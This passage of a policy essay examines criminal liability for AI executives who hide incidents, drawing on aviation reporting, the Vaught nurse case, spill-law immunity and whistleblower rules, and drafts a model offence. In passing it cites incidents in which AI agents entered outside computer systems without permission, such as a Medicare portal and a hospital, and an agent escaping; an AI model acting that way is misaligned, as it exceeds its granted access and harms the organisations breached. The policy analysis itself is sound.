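AI companies restricted what their staff could say before anyone proposed prosecuting executives for hiding incidents. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promise not to criticise it. That July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that other OpenAI agreements discouraged employees from going to regulators. The same month, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had included similar promises not to criticise the company, and said it would not enforce them.

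Such agreements matter most for findings like the virus test, which outsiders are unlikely to learn about unless an employee talks. The companies seem to have adopted them to protect their reputations, which shows that AI companies can become secretive even without the threat of prison.

For years Google, which owns one of the leading AI laboratories, automatically deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless employees chose to keep them, and many did not, even when the company was being sued. Staff also copied lawyers into ordinary business emails to make the emails look privileged. In his 2024 antitrust ruling against Google, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid creating a paper trail. That case was against the company, and no executive faced prison.

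Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies are too opaque for outsiders to check their safety claims. They compare this with Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where earlier researchers had found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. In response to the fear of paper trails, they argue that thorough records reduce a company's liability by showing that it took care.

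That is a good argument where the law punishes carelessness, because a careful company needs its records to defend itself. It is less persuasive for an offence that requires knowledge. In the hospital case, the internal write-up is the main proof that Calder's chief executive knew about the break-in. A concealment law makes such a document dangerous only to an executive who intends to keep quiet.

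### Why aviation protects people who report

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood a clearance and descended too early, narrowly missing a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme to collect reports of such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million.

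NASA removes names and other identifying details before it analyses a report, and the FAA may not use the report to penalise the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot:

1. sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of becoming aware of it;
2. broke the rule inadvertently; and
3. has not been found in violation in the past five years.

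The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or cases that show a pilot is unfit to fly. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to accident investigators, with names attached.

European aviation law calls this approach "just culture" and defines it as not punishing people for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, while refusing to tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations. Its supporters argue that most errors have causes beyond the person who made them, such as a confusing chart, and that people who fear punishment will not help find those causes.

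Accident investigators work apart from courts for the same reason. Under the international standard, an investigation's sole purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. If a crash appears to be a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion similarly examined what the agents did and largely left aside which employees were at fault.

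The comparison with pilots suits Calder's engineers better than its chief executive. A pilot who reports a near miss has little control over the charts or the schedule and risks dying in the next crash, whereas a chief executive sets the testing budget, and a bad decision usually harms strangers.

### The nurse who admitted her mistake

The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught shows what people who report incidents fear. In December 2017 Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who needed a scan. When Vaught could not find it in the electronic medicine cabinet, she overrode a safeguard and mistakenly took out a drug that paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial, and Murphey died. Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as a colleague noticed it.

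The hospital fired Vaught, reached a confidential settlement with Murphey's family and did not report the fatal error to regulators, although it should have. Its doctors told the medical examiner that Murphey had died naturally, without mentioning the drug. An anonymous tip in 2018 brought the error to light. Prosecutors then charged Vaught but not the hospital, and a jury convicted her in March 2022 of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

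After the nurse RaDonda Vaught was convicted over a fatal medication error, nurses' organisations warned that colleagues would hide their own errors. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly nurses' statements rather than counts of reported errors. Prosecutors also had grounds to argue that this was more than an honest mistake, because Vaught had missed so many warnings. "Just culture", the practice of not punishing honest errors so that staff will report them, doesn't protect gross negligence, but a nurse deciding whether to report an error can't know in advance where a prosecutor will draw the line. In 2024 Kentucky gave health workers immunity from prosecution for errors that fall short of gross negligence or deliberate misconduct.

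### Punishing only the hiding

Supporters of a concealment offence can reply that the law punished the wrong person in the Vaught case, because the nurse who admitted an error was punished while those who kept it from regulators faced no charges. An offence limited to deliberate concealment would not have applied to Vaught, and it would have given the hospital's managers a reason to report the error. Such an offence is compatible with just culture, since NASA's system does not protect a pilot who deliberately breaks a rule or never files a report.

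A 2001 Danish law protected air traffic controllers from punishment for most incidents if they reported them within 72 hours, but kept failure to report punishable. Naviair, the national air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft flying too close together roughly tripled. The law also promised confidentiality, so no one can say how much the threat of punishment contributed. The Danish case does show that people will report in large numbers under a law that punishes failure to report, provided that the law also protects those who report.

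An AI law would not give executives who report incidents the same protection if Congress also passed the Hawley-Murphy bill, because a truthful report could then be an admission of a crime. Executives would also still benefit from never looking for incidents if the offence covered only concealment.

### When people honestly disagree

Test results are a harder case than break-ins. Suppose Calder's testers ask 20 novices to plan a harmless stand-in for a virus with the model's help, and another 20 to do it with only a search engine. Eleven succeed with the model and seven without it. An engineer writes a memo calling the difference alarming, but the head of research thinks it is due to chance.

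Both views are reasonable. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about one time in six. But a test with 40 people can easily miss a real effect. Wrongly dismissing the danger could lead to many deaths, whereas a false alarm would delay Calder.

If a head of research publishes the test figures, discloses that an engineer disagreed with her about them and launches the model, she has hidden nothing. A concealment law should not make her liable, even if someone later uses the model to make a virus. If she orders the engineer to delete a memo recording the disagreement, she has hidden evidence, whichever of them was right. The case is harder if she reports only that the tests found "no significant increase". A statistician could defend those words, but most readers would think the model made no difference. Prosecutors would have to rely on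 her private messages to show that she meant to mislead.

The requirement of deliberate concealment protects an executive well against conviction but much less against investigation. After a disaster, prosecutors would show the jury an engineer's warning memo first, and people who know the outcome tend to think the danger was obvious. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise her to have engineers raise their concerns by phone, which would discourage the dissent a company needs before a launch.

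A duty to report the figures together with any written objection would reduce this problem, because neither side would have to concede that the other was right. The memo would then help the head of research, since sending it to the regulator would prove she had not hidden it.

### Too many reports

People who fear punishment for silence may also report everything. Under British anti-money-laundering law, for example, bank employees, lawyers and accountants can face up to five years in prison for failing to report a transaction that they suspected, or had reasonable grounds to suspect, involved money laundering. The authorities receive more than 850,000 reports a year. In 2019 the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, found that many were of poor quality and that fear of personal prosecution encouraged defensive reporting. The economist Előd Takáts used the term "crying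 wolf" for what happens when banks, expecting heavy fines if they miss a criminal, report so many innocent customers that investigators can no longer tell from the reports whom to look at.

AI companies could easily do the same, because agents misbehave in small ways all the time. Suppose developers send a regulator a total of 50 reports a year, of which five are serious. An official who spends two hours on each can read them all in 100 hours. If the developers protect themselves by sending 5,000, finding the same five takes 10,000 hours, or nearly six people working full time for a year. AI tools could do some of the sorting, but a company could report a serious incident and still hide it by describing it in the same bland words as the 4,995 minor ones.

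The British offence encourages over-reporting partly because it punishes people for failing to suspect something. Employees have to guess what a prosecutor might later call reasonable grounds for suspicion, so it is safer to file a report. An offence limited to deliberately hiding a clearly defined event, such as the theft of model weights, would give executives much less reason to report trivial ones. A vague definition would bring back over-reporting, since lawyers would advise reporting anything that might qualify.

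## How an offence could be drafted to favour disclosure

A good offence would make it riskier for an executive to hide a known incident without making it riskier to test a model, write up a failure or report one. That depends on the wording, and most drafting choices involve a trade-off between letting guilty executives escape liability and frightening honest ones.

### What to report and who answers for it

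Congress would do better to define the crime by a short, closed list of events, provided a company can recognise each one without predicting its consequences. The theft of model weights meets that test, and so does an agent's unauthorised entry into another organisation's computers. An open-ended phrase such as "serious danger", which the Hide No Harm bills used, would leave no incident out, but executives could not tell what it covered. Requiring actual harm, as the states mostly do, is clearer but comes too late for the first victims.

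A closed list of incidents will miss new kinds, but a wider duty to file routine confidential reports, enforced only by fines on companies, could cover them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that other high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. It also asks whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the same fault lets an AI agent into the systems of 100 organisations, one report to the government may be enough, but each victim needs its own warning.

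Test results need a different rule. If the law requires a report only when a result is dangerous, the head of research decides whether a result is dangerous. The law could avoid this by requiring companies to submit the figures from prescribed tests, whatever they show.

If only the chief executive can be guilty, subordinates can safely hide an incident from him. Britain's rule that one senior manager must be named stops managers from assuming that a colleague has made the report, but a company could name a scapegoat. US product safety law covers anyone who authorises the company's silence. The two rules work well together if the company names a senior reporting officer who can read the logs and stop a test, and the offence covers anyone who knowingly keeps an incident from that officer or orders the officer not to report it.

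### State of mind, conduct and deadline

A negligence standard would catch executives who arranged not to know, but it could also catch executives whose staff showed them faked results. Knowledge, including wilful blindness, is a fairer basis for prison. Prosecutors should also have to prove that the accused knew a report was due. Congress could make this easy to prove by requiring senior safety, security and testing staff to sign a one-page description of the duty every year.

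The law should not reward someone for destroying the proof of an incident. If prosecutors have to prove that a theft occurred, Calder's head of security may escape conviction because she deleted the transfer records. For active concealment, proof that she believed a theft had occurred should be enough.

Misprision of felony requires an act of concealment, so it does not cover an executive who reads a write-up of an incident and does nothing. A new offence could cover him but should punish him less than someone who deletes records. If both faced the same sentence, an executive who had already missed the reporting deadline would have less reason to preserve the evidence.

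A short deadline helps victims but leads to mistakes in reports, which executives may fear prosecutors will later call lies. The law could require a brief notice within 72 hours, including what the company does not yet know, and a full account within 30 days. The period should start when safety, security or testing staff record facts that support a reasonable belief in an incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, so its notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before it emailed Services Australia.

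Reports should go to the victim and to one federal office staffed around the clock. If they went straight to prosecutors, every report would feel like a confession. Aviation avoids this by having NASA collect pilots' reports. An AI office without the power to prosecute could still tell the FBI immediately about a theft of model weights so that agents could look for the thief.

### A separate duty to test and keep logs

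If the offence requires knowledge, executives can avoid liability by not finding out about incidents. A separate duty should therefore require companies to run the prescribed tests, check samples of their agents' transcripts for break-ins and keep the records. Automated checks alone would not be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

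The Medicare case shows why companies need to keep transcripts for a long time. OpenAI's agent entered the portal on 18 June, and the security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 55 days later. Deleting transcripts after 30 days could have erased the evidence before anyone looked. Keeping them for two years would be much safer. Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data raises privacy concerns, so the longest retention period should cover internal tests and agents' actions on outside systems, not every customer's conversation. The FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires developers to keep audit reports and the largest developers to keep the material supporting their outside assessments, but it sets no general rule for transcripts.

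A company that neglects this duty should normally be fined, with prison reserved for anyone who deliberately switches off logging to avoid creating evidence. The fine can be fairly modest because a missing test is easier to detect than a hidden incident. In the earlier model, an executive lost 10 by finding and disclosing an incident but only 2 on average by never looking. If auditors notice nine in ten missed tests, a penalty of about 9 adds roughly 8 to the average loss from never looking, which makes the two losses equal.

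### The privilege against self-incrimination

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from compelling people to be witnesses against themselves in a criminal case. A law that orders an executive to report an incident or face prison may conflict with this if the report helps convict him of something else. If the Hawley-Murphy bill became law, a report of the hospital break-in could be evidence that Calder's managers should have known what the agent could do. An executive who reported late would also be admitting that he missed the deadline.

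Companies do not have this privilege. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee in charge of a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors may not tell the jury that he personally produced them. Putting the duty to report on Calder rather than its chief executive therefore removes much of the problem. But a person still has to write the report, and employees keep their own privilege when the government demands their testimony.

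The closest precedent is *California v. Byers* (1971), a hit-and-run case. California required drivers involved in a crash to stop and leave their name and address. Prosecutors charged Byers with failing to do so and with the unsafe overtaking that allegedly caused the crash. He argued that stopping would have incriminated him. The Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four, without requiring the state to promise that it would not use the information against the driver.

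Chief Justice Burger, writing for four justices, reasoned that the law regulated all drivers, that most accidents involve no crime and that a name and address are neutral facts. He distinguished the law from those aimed at groups inherently suspected of crime, such as a rule that gamblers register with the tax authorities. Justice Harlan cast the fifth vote on narrower grounds. He thought the risk of self-incrimination was real, but that the law was justified because the state needed the information and demanded little of it.

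AI companies are in a lawful business, so *Byers* supports requiring them to report incidents. But an account of how an agent escaped and which managers knew reveals far more than the name and address at issue in that case, and Harlan's reasoning gives little support for compelling that much. Requiring a brief first notice that an incident has occurred is probably safe under *Byers*. Requiring the full account is more doubtful, and Congress should protect the people who give it. An executive with a valid claim to the privilege against self-incrimination could refuse to answer, but the privilege would not entitle him to lie.

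### Use immunity in the spill laws

Congress has dealt with a similar problem in pollution law. Section 103 of the Superfund law of 1980 (CERCLA) requires the person in charge of a facility to immediately report a significant release of a hazardous substance. Someone who fails to report, or knowingly reports falsely, faces up to three years in prison for a first offence. In return, the person who reports receives use immunity, which means prosecutors may not use the report, or evidence they obtain by exploiting it, against that person, except to prove perjury or a false statement.

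The Clean Water Act imposes a similar duty to report oil and chemical spills, and failing to report carries up to five years in prison. Its immunity is narrower because, since 1990, it has covered only individuals, not companies, and has not expressly covered evidence derived from the report. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government can compel incriminating testimony if it gives up using both the testimony and any evidence derived from it against the witness. The narrower immunity might be enough for a brief notice, but the Superfund version is safer for a full account.

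Under use immunity, prosecutors can still charge someone who reports a crime if they have independent evidence, such as a hospital's own logs. Use immunity also doesn't prevent civil penalties. After an oil driller reported a spill, the Coast Guard used his report to fine him $500, and the Supreme Court allowed this in *United States v. Ward* (1980) because the penalty was civil.

Immunity can still make prosecution much harder. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, gave televised testimony to Congress under immunity. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. An AI reporting office could reduce this risk by keeping reports confidential and recording who has read them. Prosecutors could also file their existing evidence with a court before seeing a report, to prove that the evidence did not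 come from it.

The immunity would also have to bind state prosecutors. In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products people use to facilitate crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). The proposal concerns crimes committed with AI rather than concealment, but it shows why a promise from federal prosecutors alone might not reassure an executive.

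### A chance to correct the record

Use immunity helps people who report on time. The TREAD Act of 2000, which Congress passed after Firestone tyres failed on Ford vehicles and many people died, also helps those who have already lied or kept quiet. It provides for up to 15 years in prison for someone who deliberately misleads the vehicle safety regulator about a defect that has caused death or serious injury. That person escapes the penalty if they:

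1. did not know, when they broke the rule, that doing so would result in an accident causing death or serious injury; and
2. correct the false or missing report within a reasonable time, which the regulator has set at 30 days.

Letting an executive who missed the deadline correct the omission without penalty addresses the problem in the earlier model, where he did better by staying quiet. He would then lose 10 by coming forward, less than the 12 he would lose on average by staying quiet.

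Executives might treat the 30 days as a penalty-free extension while a victim remains unprotected. Fines on the company should therefore run from the original deadline, and the chance to correct should end once the executive learns that an outsider has discovered the incident.

### How protection reduces the necessary punishment

In the earlier model, an executive discloses an incident if the penalty for hiding it, F, exceeds L(1 − q)/q, where L is what he loses if the incident becomes known and q is the chance that a hidden incident comes out. At q = 0.2, reducing L from 10 to 2 cuts the required F from 40 to 8.

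| Chance of discovery (q) | Required F when L = 10 | Required F when L = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 |

The required prison sentence falls just as much. If, as assumed earlier, a quarter of discovered cases end in punishment and a year in prison counts as a loss of 40, the sentence falls from four years to under ten months at q = 0.2. At q = 0.05 it falls from 19 years to just under four, which is within a five-year maximum.

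Protection works even better if only those who report receive it. As in Kaplow and Shavell's theory, the law then needs little or no extra penalty for hiding incidents, and executives have little reason to avoid looking for them.

Whether the law can reduce L to 2 depends on the incident. The law can remove the fear that a report will become evidence, keep the report confidential and forbid the company to punish whoever made it. These protections might be enough in the hospital case. In the virus-test case, most of the loss comes from delaying the launch, and immunity cannot remove that loss.

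### Keeping reports confidential

Confidentiality keeps unfixed weaknesses and the details of virus tests from people who could exploit them, and it makes executives more willing to be frank. The FRONTIER Act exempts outside assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests but does not expressly exempt incident reports, so developers would have to rely on general exemptions such as the one for confidential business information.

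A 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is a better model. It exempts companies' reports from freedom-of-information requests and generally keeps them out of evidence in court. Victims can still sue and prove the facts with other evidence. In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed an AI incident reporting programme for the Defense Department that would include protected disclosures, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

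Government records of unrepaired weaknesses at the leading AI companies would be an obvious target for spies. The first notice should therefore leave out the details needed to repeat an attack, which officials could read at the company's offices. Secrecy should have a time limit, because it can protect companies and officials from embarrassment. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a public summary could be due after the same period. Removing the company's name from the summary would do little to hide its identity, because there are so few frontier developers.

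### Alternatives to prosecution

Several other tools could encourage disclosure without putting anyone in prison.

| Tool | Effect on the chance of discovery (q) | Effect on the penalty for hiding (F) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Revenue-based fines** | None directly | Raise it, mostly for executives with large shareholdings | Other shareholders bear most of the cost |
| **Outside audits and inspectors** | Raise it | Little | They may miss what the company never recorded |
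| **Pay clawbacks** | None directly | Raise it | They matter less to executives who are already rich |
| **Bans from office** | None directly | Raise it | Officials gain influence over who runs a company |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Raises it | None directly | Employees may wait years for compensation |
| **Whistleblower rewards** | Raise it | None directly | They may encourage weak claims |

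Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes civil penalties that are based on a company's global revenue and increase with repeated violations. They would enforce a wider set of rules, including independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. The proposal deserves some credit because Anthropic would have to pay such fines itself, but the published summary mentions no penalties for individuals. Penalties should increase when a company repeatedly hides incidents, not when it repeatedly has them. Otherwise, a company that searched hard for incidents and reported them all could pay the most.

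Audits complement fines by making concealment more likely to be discovered. Under the FRONTIER Act, large developers would need a yearly audit by an outsider with no financial interest in them. The largest would also need a report from a licensed assessor at least every six months, and the government could order additional reports. But the developer would choose and pay the auditor, and could restrict note-taking and copying during the yearly audit. Government inspectors would be more independent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and doing the same at a handful of AI companies would cost comparatively little.

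A clawback forces an executive to return pay. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company can lose a year's bonuses if misconduct leads to a correction of its accounts. Taking back the Gree executives' bonuses would have cost them far more than their fines did.

Courts can also ban people from running listed companies after securities fraud. Such a ban would not cover a private company such as OpenAI, so an AI law would need its own ban covering every frontier developer. A ban could deter a salaried head of security who owns few shares, and the company could not serve it for her. The government would also need less proof to obtain a ban than to secure a criminal conviction.

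### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who can expose a hidden test result. SB 53's whistleblower rules, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The rules cover reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act, provided the employee reasonably believes that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

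If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This would make it harder for an executive to claim that nobody told him.

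Late amendments to SB 53 excluded contractors and most staff from its whistleblower protections, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The statute covers catastrophic risks that have not yet harmed anyone, contrary to the article's claim that employees are mostly protected only after harm has occurred. But the risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, so an engineer who reported the hospital break-in would probably not qualify.

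An older California law protects workers who report any violation of law, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* points out that this protection does not cover reports of serious dangers that break no law. If hiding the hospital break-in were a crime, an engineer who reported the concealment would be reporting a violation, and the older law would protect her. A concealment offence could therefore increase the chance of discovery even if prosecutors never used it.

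Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. It covers contractors and former employees, and protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Workers who won their case could get their job back and twice their lost pay. Workers would first complain to the Labor Department, but could take the case to a federal jury after 180 days (National Whistleblower Center, *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*).

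Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, object that the bill protects reports of a danger only if the company failed to "appropriately respond", so an employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. The bill also omits staff at outside organisations that test models, who may be the first to see a developer misreport a result. Gaps like these can leave many whistleblowers unprotected. Gitau and colleagues report that the Labor Department's narrow readings of Sarbanes-Oxley led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary.

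Gitau and colleagues would also fine companies up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for retaliation and add criminal penalties. They want the bill to protect shares explicitly. This matters because Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to promise never to criticise the company.

Rewards could offset part of such a loss. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied corporate frauds and found that employees exposed 41 per cent of those in health care, where rewards are common, and 14 per cent of those in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Large rewards would also require larger fines, since 30 per cent of California's $1 million maximum is only $300,000.

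The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it has no whistleblower protection or use immunity. Congress could add both without changing the bill's reporting duties.

### A model offence

An offence built from these choices might read:

> 1. **Events.** A developer must report when (a) someone copies the weights of its frontier model without permission; (b) its model enters another organisation's computer system without permission; or (c) the developer completes a test that the Reporting Office has prescribed, whatever the result.
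> 2. **Deadlines.** For (a) and (b), the developer must notify the Office, and any organisation whose system its model entered, within 72 hours after its safety, security or testing staff record facts that support a reasonable belief that the event occurred. For (c), it must send the Office the figures, with any written objection from its staff, within 10 working days and before launching the model.
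> 3. **Silence.** A person working for the developer faces up to two years in prison if they know of an event, know that a report is due and intentionally cause the developer not to make it.
> 4. **Concealment.** A person working for the developer faces up to five years in prison for falsifying or destroying records, or misleading anyone, to hide an event that the person believes has occurred. The same applies to knowingly misstating a test result in a safety report that the law requires the developer to publish.
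> 5. **Correction.** A person is not guilty if the Office receives a full and truthful report within 30 days of the deadline, and before the person learns that an outsider has discovered the event. This does not protect a person who knew that the delay was likely to cause death or serious injury.
> 6. **Use of reports.** No federal or state prosecutor may use a report, or evidence derived from it, against an individual who made or helped prepare it, except to prove that the individual knowingly made a false statement in it.
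> 7. **Opinions.** An honest opinion about what an event or a test result means is not an offence.
> 8. **Charges.** Prosecutors may bring a charge only if the Attorney General approves it in writing, with reasons.

In the stolen-weights case, the head of security is guilty of concealment. Prosecutors have to prove that she believed there had been a theft and that she relabelled it or deleted the records to hide it. They do not have to catch the thief or show that she was thinking about the FBI. If a member of her team confessed in a report to the Office that he had helped her, prosecutors could not use that report against him.

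In the virus-test case, the head of research is guilty because she signed a public report that misstated the result. If she also knew that the figures were due and withheld them from the Office, she is guilty of non-disclosure too.

In the hospital case, the chief executive is guilty of staying silent once the 30 days for correction have passed. Prosecutors need the write-up, proof that he read it and his signature on the yearly description of the duty. His guilt does not depend on whether an AI agent can commit a felony.

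Honest misjudgement is not an offence. If the head of research sends the Office the figures from the disputed test on 40 novices and the engineer's written objection, she can launch the model without committing this offence, even if the engineer turns out to be right. An engineer who mistakes a break-in for authorised access is not guilty either, because he does not know that an event has occurred. Calder might still be fined if the recorded facts should have prompted a report.

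The model offence would probably not have led to a prosecution over the Medicare breach. OpenAI's email arrived 26 days after the deadline, within the time allowed for correction, although it would also have had to be full, truthful and sent to the Office. Some will think that too lenient, since Services Australia would have had no warning in the meantime. A ten-day limit would put more pressure on executives, but it would give someone who had panicked less time to change his mind.

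### Limiting selective prosecution

A government could use such an offence against a company it disliked, or ignore it to protect one it favoured. AI companies already depend heavily on political relationships. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax" that month, then signed a safety accord with leading AI executives at the end of it. Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Neither is evidence of an abusive prosecution, but an executive could reasonably worry about giving officials another power they could abuse.

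Courts offer little protection against selective prosecution. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a defendant must show that prosecutors spared similar offenders and acted from a discriminatory purpose. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a defendant may have no similar offender to point to.

The wording of the offence therefore has to be the main safeguard against misuse. A closed list of events and a requirement of knowledge give a hostile prosecutor less room than a phrase like "serious danger". Requiring written approval, as federal hate-crime law already does, makes a senior official answerable for each charge. But the Attorney General serves the president, so approval alone does not make the decision independent. Congress could also require yearly figures for each company on how many cases the Reporting Office referred and how many of those cases prosecutors declined.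 These figures would help to expose both persecution and favouritism.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on emergency orders are another useful example. The government would have to give written reasons and tell Congress within three days, and the orders would expire unless it renewed them. The bill would also stop officials from using other powers to restrict an AI model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A concealment law could forbid officials to use incident reports for unrelated investigations, or to suspend a company's models merely because one of its executives faces charges.

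These limits do little to stop a government from refusing to prosecute its friends. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in could sue developers for civil penalties if the federal government did nothing. Giving them the same role under a concealment law would add a second enforcer without letting all 50 states bring criminal charges against AI executives.
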